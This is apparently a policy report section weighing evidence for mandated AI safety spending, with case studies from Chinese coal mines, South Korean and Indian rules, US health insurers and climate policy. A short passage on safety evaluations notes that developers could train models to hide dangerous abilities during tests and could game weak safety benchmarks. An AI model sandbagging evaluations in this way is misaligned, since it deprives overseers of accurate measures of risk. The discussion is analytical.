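A developer could meet its quota with genuine safety research that achieves very little. To prevent this, a regulator would need to tell good projects from bad ones, preferably before the developer had spent the money.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models can judge proposals for safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and tended to agree about which was better. The paper estimates that another human expert would choose the proposal the researchers preferred 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

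The human agreement figure probably overstates how often experts would agree about ordinary proposals, because Baig and colleagues had removed the pairs that divided researchers most. Agreement also doesn't prove that the experts were right, because nobody carried out both projects in each pair to see which one reduced risk more. A panel of experts could reject hopeless proposals, but a company whose project it narrowly rejected would have good grounds to appeal.

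AI models do much better when a project has a measurable goal. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models and 24 human experts used computing power to improve a score on a set of AI research problems. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). The AI agents that Chen and colleagues used to correct known faults also had tests to pass.

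Companies could easily use up a mandated safety budget by having AI agents improve scores on familiar safety tests, and the results would look impressive. But someone would still have to decide whether those tests covered the right dangers, and AI models are not yet good at that judgment. Capability research usually has clear scores too, so AI may speed it up more than it speeds up the safety research that matters most.

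### What a regulator would need to know

To enforce a spending mandate, a regulator needs to know how much computing power or money a developer has and how the developer uses it, but not how dangerous any particular model is. Compute audits could probably provide a rough answer within a few years, so premise 3 is plausible for the quantity of safety spending but much weaker for its quality.

An outcome standard avoids most of these questions, because the regulator can ignore how the developer classifies its research. But the regulator needs a reliable measure of safety. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", and good evaluations are hard to build.

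Current safety tests often give conflicting results. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Wang and colleagues found that Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had the best score of 18 models on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but the worst score for recognising harmless records on R-Judge, where it got 4 percent right. The harmful-task score depends on how much of each task an agent completes, so a model may look safe partly because it isn't very competent.

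Companies could also game a bad measure. On R-Judge's main score, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would beat five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, although it can't tell safe from unsafe. A fairer scoring rule fixes that flaw. Developers could also train a model to hide dangerous abilities during tests. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could usually catch this by giving the model extra training on the relevant tasks and reviewing how the company had trained it.

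Other industries have better measures of safety. Lifland and colleagues note that US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Engineers can estimate that chance by testing aircraft parts until they break and by studying millions of flights, but AI assessors can't use either method to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

A spending mandate that rewards the wrong research mostly wastes computing power, while an outcome standard with a bad test can lead to official approval of a dangerous model. Outcome standards wouldn't remove the need for compute audits, though. Lifland argues that even rules about safeguards usually need them, because a company could otherwise turn the safeguards off on unmonitored chips.

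## Industries where the law already sets a minimum spend

No AI developer has had to meet a legal quota for safety spending, but Chinese coal mines and South Korean builders have. India requires large companies to spend part of their profits on social causes, and the United States requires health insurers to spend most of their premiums on care. Researchers can use these rules to test premises 3 and 4 on real companies. The ideal study would compare companies subject to a rule with similar companies that are exempt, and would measure accidents as well as spending. Unfortunately, the best studies cover the charity and health insurance rules, and the evidence is weakest for the rules closest to AI safety.

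### China's compulsory safety funds

China's rule that companies in certain industries set aside money for safety is the closest existing equivalent to the spending mandate proposed for AI. *Research on the set-aside, use and administration for work safety expenses* (Ma, Xu and Ma, 2023) traces the rule to a 2002 law that made companies responsible for funding safe working conditions. Coal mines had to start setting money aside in 2004 and fireworks makers in 2006, and a 2012 rule covered nine industries.

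China's current rule is *关于印发《企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法》的通知* (2022), a notice from the Ministry of Finance and the Ministry of Emergency Management on how companies must set aside and use safety funds. Each company keeps its own fund and may use it only to improve safety, so the rule is a spending mandate rather than a levy. It covers 12 types of business, and the amounts depend on the danger and size of the business.

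| Activity | Amount the company must set aside |
|---|---|
| Coal mines prone to gas outbursts or rock bursts | 50 yuan per tonne |
| Coal mines with a lot of gas, complex groundwater or easily ignited seams | 30 yuan per tonne |
| Other underground coal mines | 15 yuan per tonne |
| Open-pit coal mines | 5 yuan per tonne |
| Building railways, housing and urban rail | 3% of construction cost |
| Building roads, ports and municipal works | 1.5% of construction cost |
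| Making or storing hazardous goods | 4.5% of the first 10 million yuan of revenue, falling in steps to 0.2% of revenue above 1 billion |

The most dangerous coal mines must spend ten times as much on safety per tonne as open-pit mines. Inspectors can check the tonnage by weighing the coal and the danger by measuring gas. A similar rule for AI would need an equally clear way to rank models by danger.

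For hazardous goods, the required percentage of revenue falls as companies grow. A chemical company with revenue of 10 million yuan must set aside 4.5 percent of it, while one with revenue of 1.2 billion yuan must set aside about 7.8 million, or 0.65 percent. (Ma and colleagues get 3.37 million for the same example because they misplace a decimal point.) A falling percentage makes sense if large plants can protect each worker more cheaply. It would suit AI badly, because the largest developers build the most dangerous models, and because the minimum that rose with wealth worked best in the experiments by Keser and colleagues.

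### What Chinese companies can count as safety

The 2022 rule includes several provisions against relabelling. Companies can't use the fund for wages, apart from rewards for workers who report hazards, or for safety equipment that other rules already require them to install when they build a new plant. Ma and colleagues also list fines, security guards and the running costs of production equipment as expenses the fund can't cover. Excluding wages prevents a company from renaming its staff as safety officers, but it would make little sense for AI, where much of the safety budget pays researchers.

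Other parts of the definition are loose. Coal mines can use the fund for mechanisation, smart equipment and robots, which keep miners away from danger but can also raise output. Every industry's list ends with a general category for other spending directly related to safety. China's regulators therefore face the same problem as anyone trying to separate AI safety research from capability research, even though a ventilation fan is much easier to classify than an AI experiment.

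Companies also have to set the money aside sooner than they have to spend it. A company that spends less than 60 percent of the year's required amount must send the authorities a written explanation that its board or shareholders have reviewed. For example, an ordinary underground mine that produces a million tonnes of coal a year has to set aside 15 million yuan but can spend as little as 9 million without giving an explanation. If it left the other 6 million in the fund each year, the fund would hold 45 million yuan after seven and a half years. That is three times the annual requirement, and the mine could then stop paying in until the balance fell.

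China's rule gives priority to spending that brings a company up to legal safety standards or corrects problems that inspectors have found. The mandate therefore adds less new safety work, because the company had to do these things anyway. But the priority also directs money to known hazards, which a percentage requirement alone would not do. In effect, China uses its spending mandate to make sure companies can afford to meet its outcome standards.

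### How well companies comply

The Chinese government has had trouble finding out how much companies set aside for safety. In 2017, when the coal rule was 13 years old, the State Administration of Work Safety ordered a national survey of how much companies had set aside, used and left unspent (*国家安全监管总局办公厅关于开展企业安全生产费用提取和使用情况调查的通知*, 2017).

Ma and colleagues describe weak supervision, poor communication between companies' safety and finance departments, and small-business owners who see the fund as a cost with no return. They expect that some companies will inevitably fail to set the money aside, but don't estimate how many.

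Officials were still working on these problems in 2026. LexisNexis' *MEM Proposes Measures to Strengthen Management of Work Safety Expenditures by Enterprises* (2026) describes draft guidance that called for strict use of the required rates, better data analysis and an improved list of forbidden uses. A government can write a safety quota into law and keep it there for two decades, which supports part of premise 3. Enforcing the quota has been much harder, even though safety spending is defined largely as physical equipment.

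### Whether the funds made mines safer

Chinese coal mining has become far less deadly. Nie and Zhao (2015), in *Financial Leverage and Employee Death*, report an average of 4,643 deaths a year between 2000 and 2011. According to *Characteristics of coal resources in China and statistical analysis and preventive measures*, the death rate fell from 0.106 per million tonnes in 2017 to 0.044 in 2021. China mined 4.13 billion tonnes in 2021, which implies about 180 deaths.

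*Analysis of the Correlation between Occupational Accidents and Economic Factors in China* compares national figures for 2000 to 2019 and finds that safety investment grew while accidents generally declined. But wages, household consumption and research spending also grew, so the comparison can't separate the effect of safety spending from the effect of China becoming richer.

The official death counts may also be too low. A Chinese disciplinary official said coal mine accidents rebounded sharply in 2023 and that mines frequently concealed accidents, according to Global Times. A new national guideline also ended the construction of coal mines below a certain size. Small mines had long been the most dangerous, so a shift towards large ones would reduce deaths even if no mine spent more on safety.

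Nie and Zhao provide the best evidence that spending on safety itself saves lives. They combined accident reports with company accounts for 22,076 observations, each covering one coal company in one year between 2001 and 2006. Companies with more debt invested less in safety and had more deaths. To test whether debt was the cause, they used the average debt of companies in each province to predict each company's debt, and found the same result. They also allowed for the number of deaths in the previous year.

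These results support premise 4 because they connect deaths to money that companies failed to spend on safety. But debt in a province could reflect other local problems, such as lax inspectors. The data also include only 2,814 deaths over six years, roughly a tenth of the number expected from the national average.

The same study cites an estimate that in 2006, two years after the coal rule began, China's mines were still at least 68.9 billion yuan short of the safety investment they needed. They had invested only about 1.9 percent of their sales. The government held down coal prices to help power companies, which left state-owned mines with little profit to invest in safety, despite the legal minimum.

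Deaths in the dataset fell from 755 in 2003 to 267 in 2006, with most of the improvement in the last year. Nie and Zhao think penalties were probably one of the main reasons. From 2005, the compensation for a miner's death rose from $10,000 to $25,000 and the total fine from $18,750 to $125,000. Some of the fall may reflect small accidents going unreported, which would explain why recorded accidents dropped from more than 350 to 84 while the average deaths per accident rose to 3.2.

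Independent inspectors also seem to have mattered. Nie and Jiang (2011), in *政企合谋与矿难*, studied collusion between officials and state-owned mines from 1995 to 2005. They couldn't observe collusion directly, so they used three facts about each province's deputy governor for safety: whether he was a local, was in his fifth year in office, or had been over 50 when he took the job. These measures had no significant connection with death rates while the central government ran the mines, but they predicted more deaths from 1998 to 2002, when provinces ran them. The connection became insignificant again after 2003, when the national safety regulator became independent of local government and coal production.

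The third period lasted only three years, so the study could have missed a smaller effect. Even so, it points to a danger for AI. A government that wants its national companies to win a race may not want its inspectors to find many problems.

Safety spending also appears to have diminishing returns. Wang (2007), in *煤炭企业的安全经济效益分析*, compared safety spending per tonne with accidents and deaths at coal companies in Henan province, and found a range in which spending had clear benefits. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear relationship between safety investment and performance in high-risk enterprises*, studied 1,016 listed Chinese companies and found that safety investment improved business performance up to a point and harmed it after that. They didn't measure accidents, but their result fits premise 2. Companies have a selfish reason to spend some money on safety, and a law matters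 most for spending beyond the point where it benefits them.

### Construction budgets and subcontractors

South Korea requires builders to budget for safety in proportion to the cost of a project. For general construction, Ma and colleagues give the minimum as 1.86 percent of labour and material costs. Builders must spend more than half of the safety budget before the project is 70 percent complete, because guard rails bought in the last week protect very few workers. A mandate for AI could include a similar deadline, because safety work in Gan's model was most valuable at the beginning.

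Timing rules don't prevent the money from shrinking as it passes down a chain of contractors. Lee and Ham (2025) argue that general contractors push costs and responsibility onto subcontractors, who then can't afford enough safety staff, and that this reduces the safety system to a "mere formality". Construction still has the largest share of South Korea's industrial accidents, but this doesn't show whether the minimum spend helps, because nobody knows how many accidents there would be without it.

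China had the same difficulty. Its 2012 rule prohibited builders from cutting the safety budget to win a contract, but the two ministries' *企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法修订情况的说明* (2022), which explains the draft of the current rule, acknowledged that low bids and disguised diversion of safety money persisted. Clients must now pay contractors at least half of the safety money within a month of the start of work, and contractors must return whatever is left at the end.

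Giving the client any unspent safety money removes the contractor's reward for skimping, but it also leaves the client with little reason to insist that the contractor spend the money. A rule of this kind needs an inspector who doesn't gain when the money goes unspent.

### South Korea's 7 percent rule for financial security

South Korean financial companies once had to devote at least 7 percent of their technology budgets to security. That rule has lapsed, which fits a wider move away from detailed rules on financial security. Asia Business Daily reported on a plan to state the main principles in law, abolish the detailed provisions and hold companies responsible if security failed. Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* describes a February 2025 revision that cut the number of detailed rules from 293 to 166.

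In September 2025, the credit card company Lotte Card revealed that hackers had stolen the personal data of about 3 million customers, according to Lokmat Times' *Financial regulator in S. Korea calls on credit card firms*. Politicians soon focused on its security budget. Asia Business Daily's *Lotte Card's Information Security Budget Share Plunged to 9% Last Year* reported that the share of the company's technology budget spent on security had fallen from 14.2 percent in 2020 to 9.0 percent.

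Both figures are above 7 percent, so the old rule would not have prevented the decline or the breach. The eight major card companies together were also above the old minimum, spending about 10 percent of their technology budgets on security between 2020 and 2025, according to Jun (2025) in *Lotte Card data breach puts spotlight on low cybersecurity investment*. The Korea Times (2025) gives 9.6 percent as the average for South Korean finance and insurance, and 13 percent as typical of leading financial institutions worldwide.

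Lotte Card looks much worse when security spending is measured against its total budget. The share was 0.3 percent, the lowest of the card companies, while several rivals spent about 1 percent. Combined with security's share of its technology budget, this figure implies that technology made up only about 3 percent of Lotte Card's total budget, compared with about 10 percent for a rival that spent a tenth of its technology budget on security. A company that spends little on technology can still devote a respectable share of that spending to security. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge had a related flaw, because its size also depended on what the 20 percent was measured against.

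After the breach, South Korea promised reform, and regulators were re-examining the country's security "from scratch", Lee (2025) reported in *South Korea vows systemic cybersecurity reset after KT, Lotte Card incidents*. The changes that followed relied more on penalties than on spending quotas. According to Herald Business, amended rules let the authorities reduce a company's fine by up to 40 percent if it has consistently invested in data protection. The head of the financial regulator also promised heavier sanctions for companies with weak controls.

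Unlike a fixed share, a discount on fines rewards a company for investing more even when it is already above the minimum. But it only matters to companies that expect to be fined. A developer that thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, or that it wouldn't survive one, would gain little from the discount.

### How India's floor became a ceiling

India's Companies Act of 2013 requires large companies to spend at least 2 percent of their average profit over the previous three years on social causes such as education and health. It covers companies with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees, revenue of at least 10 billion or profit of at least 50 million. At first, a company that spent less only had to explain why. Since 2021, such a company has had to transfer the unspent money to designated accounts or public funds, and can be fined if it doesn't.

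The size thresholds let researchers compare companies just inside the law with similar companies just outside it. Dharmapala and Khanna (2018), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that the law increased social spending. Companies that had been spending less than 2 percent raised their spending, although large companies that had been spending more than 2 percent reduced it.

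Suppose two companies each make a profit of 1 billion rupees, and one has been spending nothing on social causes while the other has been spending 4 percent. If both move to the 2 percent the law requires, each spends 20 million rupees and the total stays at 40 million, so the causes gain nothing even though both companies comply. India's result was better because it had many more low spenders than generous ones.

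Some of the decline among the highest spenders may have been ordinary fluctuation, since companies that spend unusually much in one year often spend less in the next. The law also gave generous companies a reason to cut back. Before it, a company could use social spending to show that it was more responsible than its rivals, but making a payment required of every company doesn't show that. Safety-minded AI developers also compete partly on their reputation for responsibility. If a law set the minimum at 5 percent of computing power and the most careful developer was using 10 percent, its managers would find it harder to defend the difference to investors.

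A legislature could forbid companies above the minimum from reducing the share they spend. This would protect existing spending, but it would also punish the most generous companies, and others would hesitate to exceed the minimum in case they could never reduce their spending again. A minimum above what any company now spends would avoid this problem but face stronger opposition.

At least some of the spending under the Indian law was new. *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?* (Manchiraju and Rajgopal, 2017) found that the law reduced share prices by an average of 4.1 percent at the companies it forced to spend. Investors would have had little reason to mind if companies could meet the requirement entirely by relabelling existing spending. But a loss to shareholders doesn't show that the public benefited, and neither study measured whether the money improved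 anyone's health or education.

### Why American insurers let costs rise

Since 2011, American health insurers have had to spend a minimum share of premiums on medical care and improving its quality. The minimum is 80 percent for plans sold to individuals and small employers and 85 percent for plans sold to large employers. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers. Congress wanted to limit how much insurers spent on administration and kept as profit.

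The rule gave insurers little reason to save money on care. Suppose the law requires an insurer to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical claims, and it collects $100 in premiums and pays $70 in claims. It could refund $10 and keep $20 for administration and profit. It would also keep $20 if it let claims rise to $80, so it loses nothing by paying the $10 to hospitals instead. If it lowered its premium to $87.50, of which $70 is 80 percent, it would keep only $17.50.

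*Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) compared insurers by how far below the minimum they had been before the rule took effect. Claims costs rose by almost exactly the amount needed to close the gap, 7 percent in the individual market and 2 percent in the group market. Premiums didn't fall.

The rule worked almost perfectly at raising spending. Most of the increase would not have happened without it, since insurers closer to the minimum raised their costs less. It is less clear whether patients benefited, because higher claims can come from more treatment, or from an insurer that stopped bargaining hard with hospitals and paid more for the same treatment.

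An AI developer with a fixed safety quota would have a similar incentive. If it found a way to do the same safety work for half the price, it would still have to spend its full quota, so it would gain nothing unless it had better safety projects to spend the savings on. A quota in computing power might be worse than one in money, because the easiest way to fill it is to run the same experiments less efficiently.

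### Safety money that PG&E spent elsewhere

On 9 September 2010, a gas pipeline owned by the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. Reviews ordered by the state's utility regulator later found that, over about 15 years, PG&E had collected more than $100 million from customers for gas safety and operations and used it for other purposes, including shareholder profits and executive bonuses.

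PG&E's regulator had approved prices that covered a certain amount of safety work, but it didn't make the company spend each dollar as planned, so this was not a spending mandate like China's. A utility in that position can increase its profit by postponing maintenance, and customers can't tell until something breaks.

Diverting the money may not have caused the explosion. The pipe had a defective weld from the 1950s, and federal investigators also blamed poor record-keeping and a weak inspection programme. A better-funded programme might have found the weld, but only if PG&E had looked in the right place. The case is as relevant to AI subsidies and tax credits as to mandates, because any scheme that pays a company for safety in advance needs someone to check afterwards what the company bought.

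### What the more successful rules had in common

The table compares the five spending rules on the four features that matter most for an AI mandate. It omits PG&E because no law set a minimum spend for the company.

| Rule | Did spending rise? | Was it additional? | Was it well spent? | Did harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's safety funds | Yes, as the economy grew | Unknown | Mixed, with some diversion | Coal deaths fell greatly, for several reasons |
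| South Korea's construction budgets | Unknown | Unknown | Doubtful where contractors pass costs down | Unknown |
| South Korea's 7 percent rule | Unknown | Probably little for companies already above 7 percent | Unknown | Unknown |
| India's 2 percent rule | Yes | Partly, since generous companies cut back | Unknown | Unknown |
| US insurance rule | Yes | Mostly | Doubtful | Unknown |

Governments can make companies spend more by setting a minimum above what many of them already spend. Low-spending companies in India and low-ratio insurers in America both moved towards the required figure. Spending is easy to measure in both cases, and insurers must also automatically pay refunds if they miss the target. These results support the part of premise 3 about setting and enforcing a minimum.

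None of the rules provides strong evidence for premise 4. The only large fall in harm was in Chinese coal mining, where the government also raised fines, made the regulator more independent and moved production away from small mines during the same two decades. The debt study suggests that safety money saved lives there, but not that the compulsory funds supplied the money. If the funds helped, they probably did so as part of this package, in which inspectors could order a mine to fix a hazard and the fund could pay for the repair.

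China's set-aside rates also rise with the danger of the mine, whereas the Indian and American percentages are the same however careful a company is. Linking the rate to danger sends more money to places where it can prevent more deaths. The Chinese government has revised the rates as it learned more, and in 2022 it raised the rate for mines prone to gas outbursts from 30 to 50 yuan per tonne.

Coal miners died every week, so inspectors could see which mines were dangerous, which precautions worked and whether the national total was falling. A similar record could build up for ordinary AI failures, such as agents that delete files or break into other companies' systems. But for a catastrophe that has never happened, a regulator would have to set the required spending rate without any record of deaths to guide it.

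## What individual action, voluntary pledges and laws have done for the climate

Premise 5 is that climate laws have worked where private effort did not. Climate policy is a good place to test such a claim because researchers can measure greenhouse gases in tonnes, whoever released them. They convert gases other than carbon dioxide (CO2) into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. Most of the evidence concerns carbon prices, standards, subsidies and pledges, with much less on spending mandates like the one proposed for AI.

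### What households can save

In 2017, Seth Wynes and Kimberly Nicholas estimated that living without a car saves about 2.4 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, skipping one return flight across the Atlantic saves 1.6 tonnes, and eating only plants saves 0.8 tonnes a year. Someone who did all three would save 4.8 tonnes. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, so if a tenth of Americans did all three, world emissions would fall by about 0.3 percent.

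Larger estimates assume that many more people take part. In 2009, Thomas Dietz and colleagues studied 17 kinds of household action, such as insulating a house or buying a more efficient car. They estimated how many Americans would take each action if the most effective known programmes, short of new regulation, covered the whole country. They calculated that US emissions would be 7.4 percent lower after ten years.

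Real programmes have achieved less. The best known sends people letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Hunt Allcott found that these letters reduced energy use by about 2 percent in trials covering 600,000 American households. In 2019, Claudia Nisa and colleagues combined randomised trials of many such programmes and found a very small effect while the programmes lasted and no evidence of any benefit afterwards.

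The lockdowns of 2020 give a rough upper bound on what people could achieve by travelling and buying less. In early April, when much of the world was under restrictions, daily CO2 emissions were about 17 percent below their 2019 average, according to a team led by Corinne Le Quéré. Almost half of the drop came from road and other surface transport. Over the whole year, fossil fuel emissions fell by about 5 percent, and most of that drop had reversed by the end of 2021.

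Few people would voluntarily give up as much as governments then forced them to, yet more than four fifths of emissions continued even in April because power stations, factories and heating systems kept running. This limit on what people can cut doesn't apply to those who replace their equipment, since a household with a heat pump and an electric car can cut its emissions while living much as before. But it depends on the power company for clean electricity, and often on a subsidy to buy the equipment.

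### Whether small steps weaken support for larger ones

Personal action could also do harm if it distracted people from laws. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, behavioural scientists who had long worked on changing individual behaviour, came to believe that their field had made this mistake. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), they call measures aimed at individuals "i-frame" and changes to the surrounding system "s-frame". They write that i-frame measures had disappointing results and, worse, encouraged researchers to treat social problems as problems of individual behaviour.

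They also argue that this focus helps companies that oppose systemic change. For example, they cite the oil company BP, which promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint in the 2000s and offered people a calculator to work out their own. A driver who feels responsible for her emissions may be less inclined to ask what BP should do about its products.

Loewenstein had already tested part of this argument with David Hagmann and Emily Ho in six experiments published in 2019. They asked people whether they would support a carbon tax. Some participants could also choose a much milder measure, which would enrol households in green electricity plans unless they opted out. Participants were less likely to support the tax when the milder measure was available, even if they were involved in making policy. The effect disappeared when participants learned how little the milder measure would achieve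 and saw the tax as less costly.

This suggests that small measures weaken support for large ones mainly when people overestimate the small ones. But in experiments with people in Australia and Iran, reading about individual climate solutions did not reduce support for systemic ones. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber found in 2021 that attention to personal behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. All of these studies measured survey answers, and nobody knows how much of these effects lasts until an election.

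Another reply to Chater and Loewenstein is that they leave out people who act together. About one in ten Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and Congress passed a strict clean air law that December. The protest may not have caused the law, but legislators had good reason to think voters wanted one. Individuals therefore did more as citizens than they could have as consumers. Premise 5 contrasts private effort and law too sharply, because a law against pollution usually starts with people who demand it.

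Companies can also shape laws, so moving the debate from personal habits to legislation doesn't free it from their influence.

### What companies did voluntarily

In the 1990s, the US government invited companies to join several voluntary climate programmes. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho studied Climate Challenge, a programme for electricity companies, and found that members as a group reduced their emissions no more than non-members. Companies that joined early cut their emissions more than those that joined late, which suggests that some latecomers wanted the reputation without paying to cut emissions.

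William Pizer, Richard Morgenstern and Jhih-Shyang Shih compared manufacturers in two other programmes with similar manufacturers outside them. They concluded that membership changed spending on fuel and electricity by no more than 10 percent, and probably by less than 5 percent. They found almost no evidence of an effect on fuel spending.

Companies now set their own targets, often for "net zero", which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit. In 2022, the NewClimate Institute, a German research group, examined the pledges of 25 large companies. On average, the pledges committed the companies to cutting emissions by only 40 percent, although they sounded like promises to eliminate emissions.

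Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed up on 1,041 companies whose emissions targets expired in 2020. About 60 percent reported meeting the target, 9 percent missed it, and 31 percent stopped mentioning it. The press reported on only three of the companies that failed, and investors didn't noticeably punish the failures. Companies choose their own targets and can choose easy ones, so meeting a target doesn't necessarily mean a company cut its emissions by much.

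Some of the reported cuts also involve little real reduction in emissions. A company can buy certificates from a wind farm and count its own electricity as clean, even if the wind farm would have produced the same power anyway. Anders Bjørn and colleagues estimated in 2022 that, if this practice continued, 42 percent of the cuts in electricity emissions promised by a group of companies with science-based targets would not be real. These companies were relabelling their electricity without any threat of a fine.

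Joint pledges have also been hard to sustain. More than 100 banks joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance after its launch in 2021 and promised to align their lending with climate goals. The largest American banks left around the start of 2025, and the remaining members voted to close the alliance that October. Competition was part of the reason, but American politicians had also threatened members with legal action.

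### Which policies came before large cuts

Most studies of climate laws start with a well-known policy and test whether it worked. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) instead searched for large, lasting falls in emissions, then looked for policies that might explain them. Their data covered four sectors in 41 countries, which together produced 81 percent of world emissions in 2019. Those countries introduced or tightened about 1,500 climate policies between 1998 and 2022.

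For each sector, a statistical model estimated a country's expected emissions based on its income, population, weather and previous trend, and on what happened in other countries. If emissions from power stations fell by 30 percent in one country and by 10 percent in similar countries, only the difference of roughly 20 percentage points would count as a break. The model detected 69 breaks, with an average size of 19.4 percent.

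| Sector | Number of breaks | Average fall in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 24 | 22.7% |
| Transport | 19 | 12.6% |
| Industry | 16 | 18.4% |
| Electricity | 10 | 26.0% |

Of the 69 breaks, 63 happened within two years of a new or stricter policy, and most of those 63 coincided with two or more policies. The method could detect only falls of at least 4.5 to 13 percent, depending on the sector and country group, so it would miss a policy that cut emissions by 3 percent. The results therefore don't show that 63 policies worked and more than 1,400 failed.

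The matching of breaks to policies is weaker evidence than it first seems, because many breaks would have had a policy at around the same time by chance. About 1,500 policies were spread over 41 countries and four sectors, so each sector in each country got a new or stricter policy every two or three years on average. The evidence is strongest where other studies support it, as they do for British power stations.

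Britain set a minimum carbon price for power companies in 2013, and the model detected breaks in 2015 and 2016. Earlier research gave most of the credit to the price. But Britain also subsidised renewable energy, tightened air pollution standards and announced that it would close its coal plants. A company deciding whether to repair an old coal plant had to consider all of these, so it is hard to say how much each achieved.

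Most kinds of policy had larger effects in combination. In the buildings sector, bans and phase-outs were associated with an average fall in emissions of about 32 percent when they were part of a mix and 13 percent when used alone. Taxes were the exception, as they were associated with large cuts even without other policies. Pricing did especially well in industry, where companies try to maximise profit and so respond to changes in their costs.

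Stechemesser and colleagues found no successful carbon price in the electricity sector of developing countries, although carbon prices made up about 13 percent of the policies there. The OECD (2025), which supplied the policy data, attributes this partly to carbon prices being too low. Power companies also have little reason to respond to a carbon price when the government controls what they charge for electricity. A law that works in one economy can therefore have no effect in another.

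### What carbon prices achieved

A carbon price makes companies pay for each tonne they emit, through either a tax or permits they must buy. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combines 80 studies, selected from 16,748, of what happened after governments introduced 21 carbon pricing schemes. Emissions were 10.4 percent lower on average than they would have been without the price.

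Studies that find a clear effect are more likely to get published, which can make a policy look better than it is. When the researchers kept only estimates with enough statistical power to be reliable, the average fell to 6.8 percent. Nearly half of the 80 studies had a medium or high risk of bias in their design, but excluding them hardly changed the average.

Before the correction for publication bias, China's pilot schemes reduced emissions by about 13 percent, the European Union's by 7 percent and British Columbia's tax by 5 percent. The carbon price did not explain these differences. Even a low price may prompt companies to make cheap changes they had overlooked. But a scheme's estimated effect could also include the effects of other policies. When China's industrial emissions fell in 2016, for example, the government had also reduced fossil fuel subsidies and made it easier to finance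 efficient equipment.

Green (2021), in *Does Carbon Pricing Reduce Emissions?*, reviewed 37 studies and concluded, less optimistically, that carbon prices generally cut emissions by 0 to 2 percent a year. The two reviews differ more in emphasis than in their findings, since a total cut of 6.8 percent over five years is about 1.4 percent a year. Carbon prices have reduced emissions, but only modestly at the prices governments have been willing to charge.

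Researchers had evaluated only 20 of the 73 schemes in place in 2023, so the performance of most schemes is also unknown. If researchers tend to study the more prominent schemes, the average for all 73 could be lower.

### Forcing carmakers to invent cleaner engines

Carbon prices mostly encourage companies to use existing technology, but the US clean air law of 1970 demanded technology that carmakers said they didn't have. It required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by 1975, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxide by 1976. Manufacturers faced fines of up to $10,000, more than twice the price of a typical new car, for each car they sold that didn't meet the limits.

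American carmakers protested that they could not meet the deadline. In 1973, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave them another year and set weaker temporary limits, and Congress later granted more delays. Even the temporary limits were strict enough that most 1975 models had a catalytic converter, a device that cleans exhaust gases. Honda showed that its new engine could meet the original 1975 limits without one, which made the carmakers' claim much harder to believe.

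The full limit on unburned fuel took effect in 1980 and the one on carbon monoxide in 1981, so companies achieved the 90 percent cuts about six years late. According to the EPA, new cars today emit around 99 percent less of the common air pollutants than 1970 models did. These limits concerned smog and health, not greenhouse gases, but they are among the best evidence that a law can lead companies to develop a new technology as well as adopt an existing one.

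The law set an outcome standard, and an inspector could check compliance by putting a car on a test stand and measuring its exhaust. A carmaker could still cheat the test. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. Independent researchers had exposed the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

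### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest case for binding rules on a global environmental problem. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The best known of these chemicals, CFCs, were used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Every UN member state has ratified the treaty, and production and use of the chemicals it originally covered have fallen by about 99 percent. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

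Private action helped reduce CFC use at first. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained them, and manufacturers began to switch to alternatives before the US government banned most such sprays in 1978. But consumers had no easy way to avoid CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners or factories, and world production began to rise again in the 1980s.

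The Montreal Protocol barred its members from trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so countries that refused to sign lost suppliers and customers. Rich countries also paid much of the cost of replacing CFCs in poorer ones. These terms made joining the better choice for a country as long as enough others joined, so the problem became less like a prisoner's dilemma and closer to a stag hunt.

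The treaty also addressed an easier problem than climate policy does. A few companies made most CFCs. DuPont, the largest, opposed regulation for years, then supported international limits in 1986, when it had prospects of selling the substitutes. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and their producers include governments that depend on the revenue.

Enforcement has worked fairly well because air samples can reveal cheating even when a factory is hidden. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions dropped within a few years.

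CFCs also trap heat, so the treaty has done a lot for the climate. Guus Velders and colleagues calculated in 2007 that by 2010 it would be preventing emissions equivalent to about 10 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. That is roughly five times the cut required by the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding limits on greenhouse gases. Premise 5 would be well supported if most climate laws were as effective as this one.

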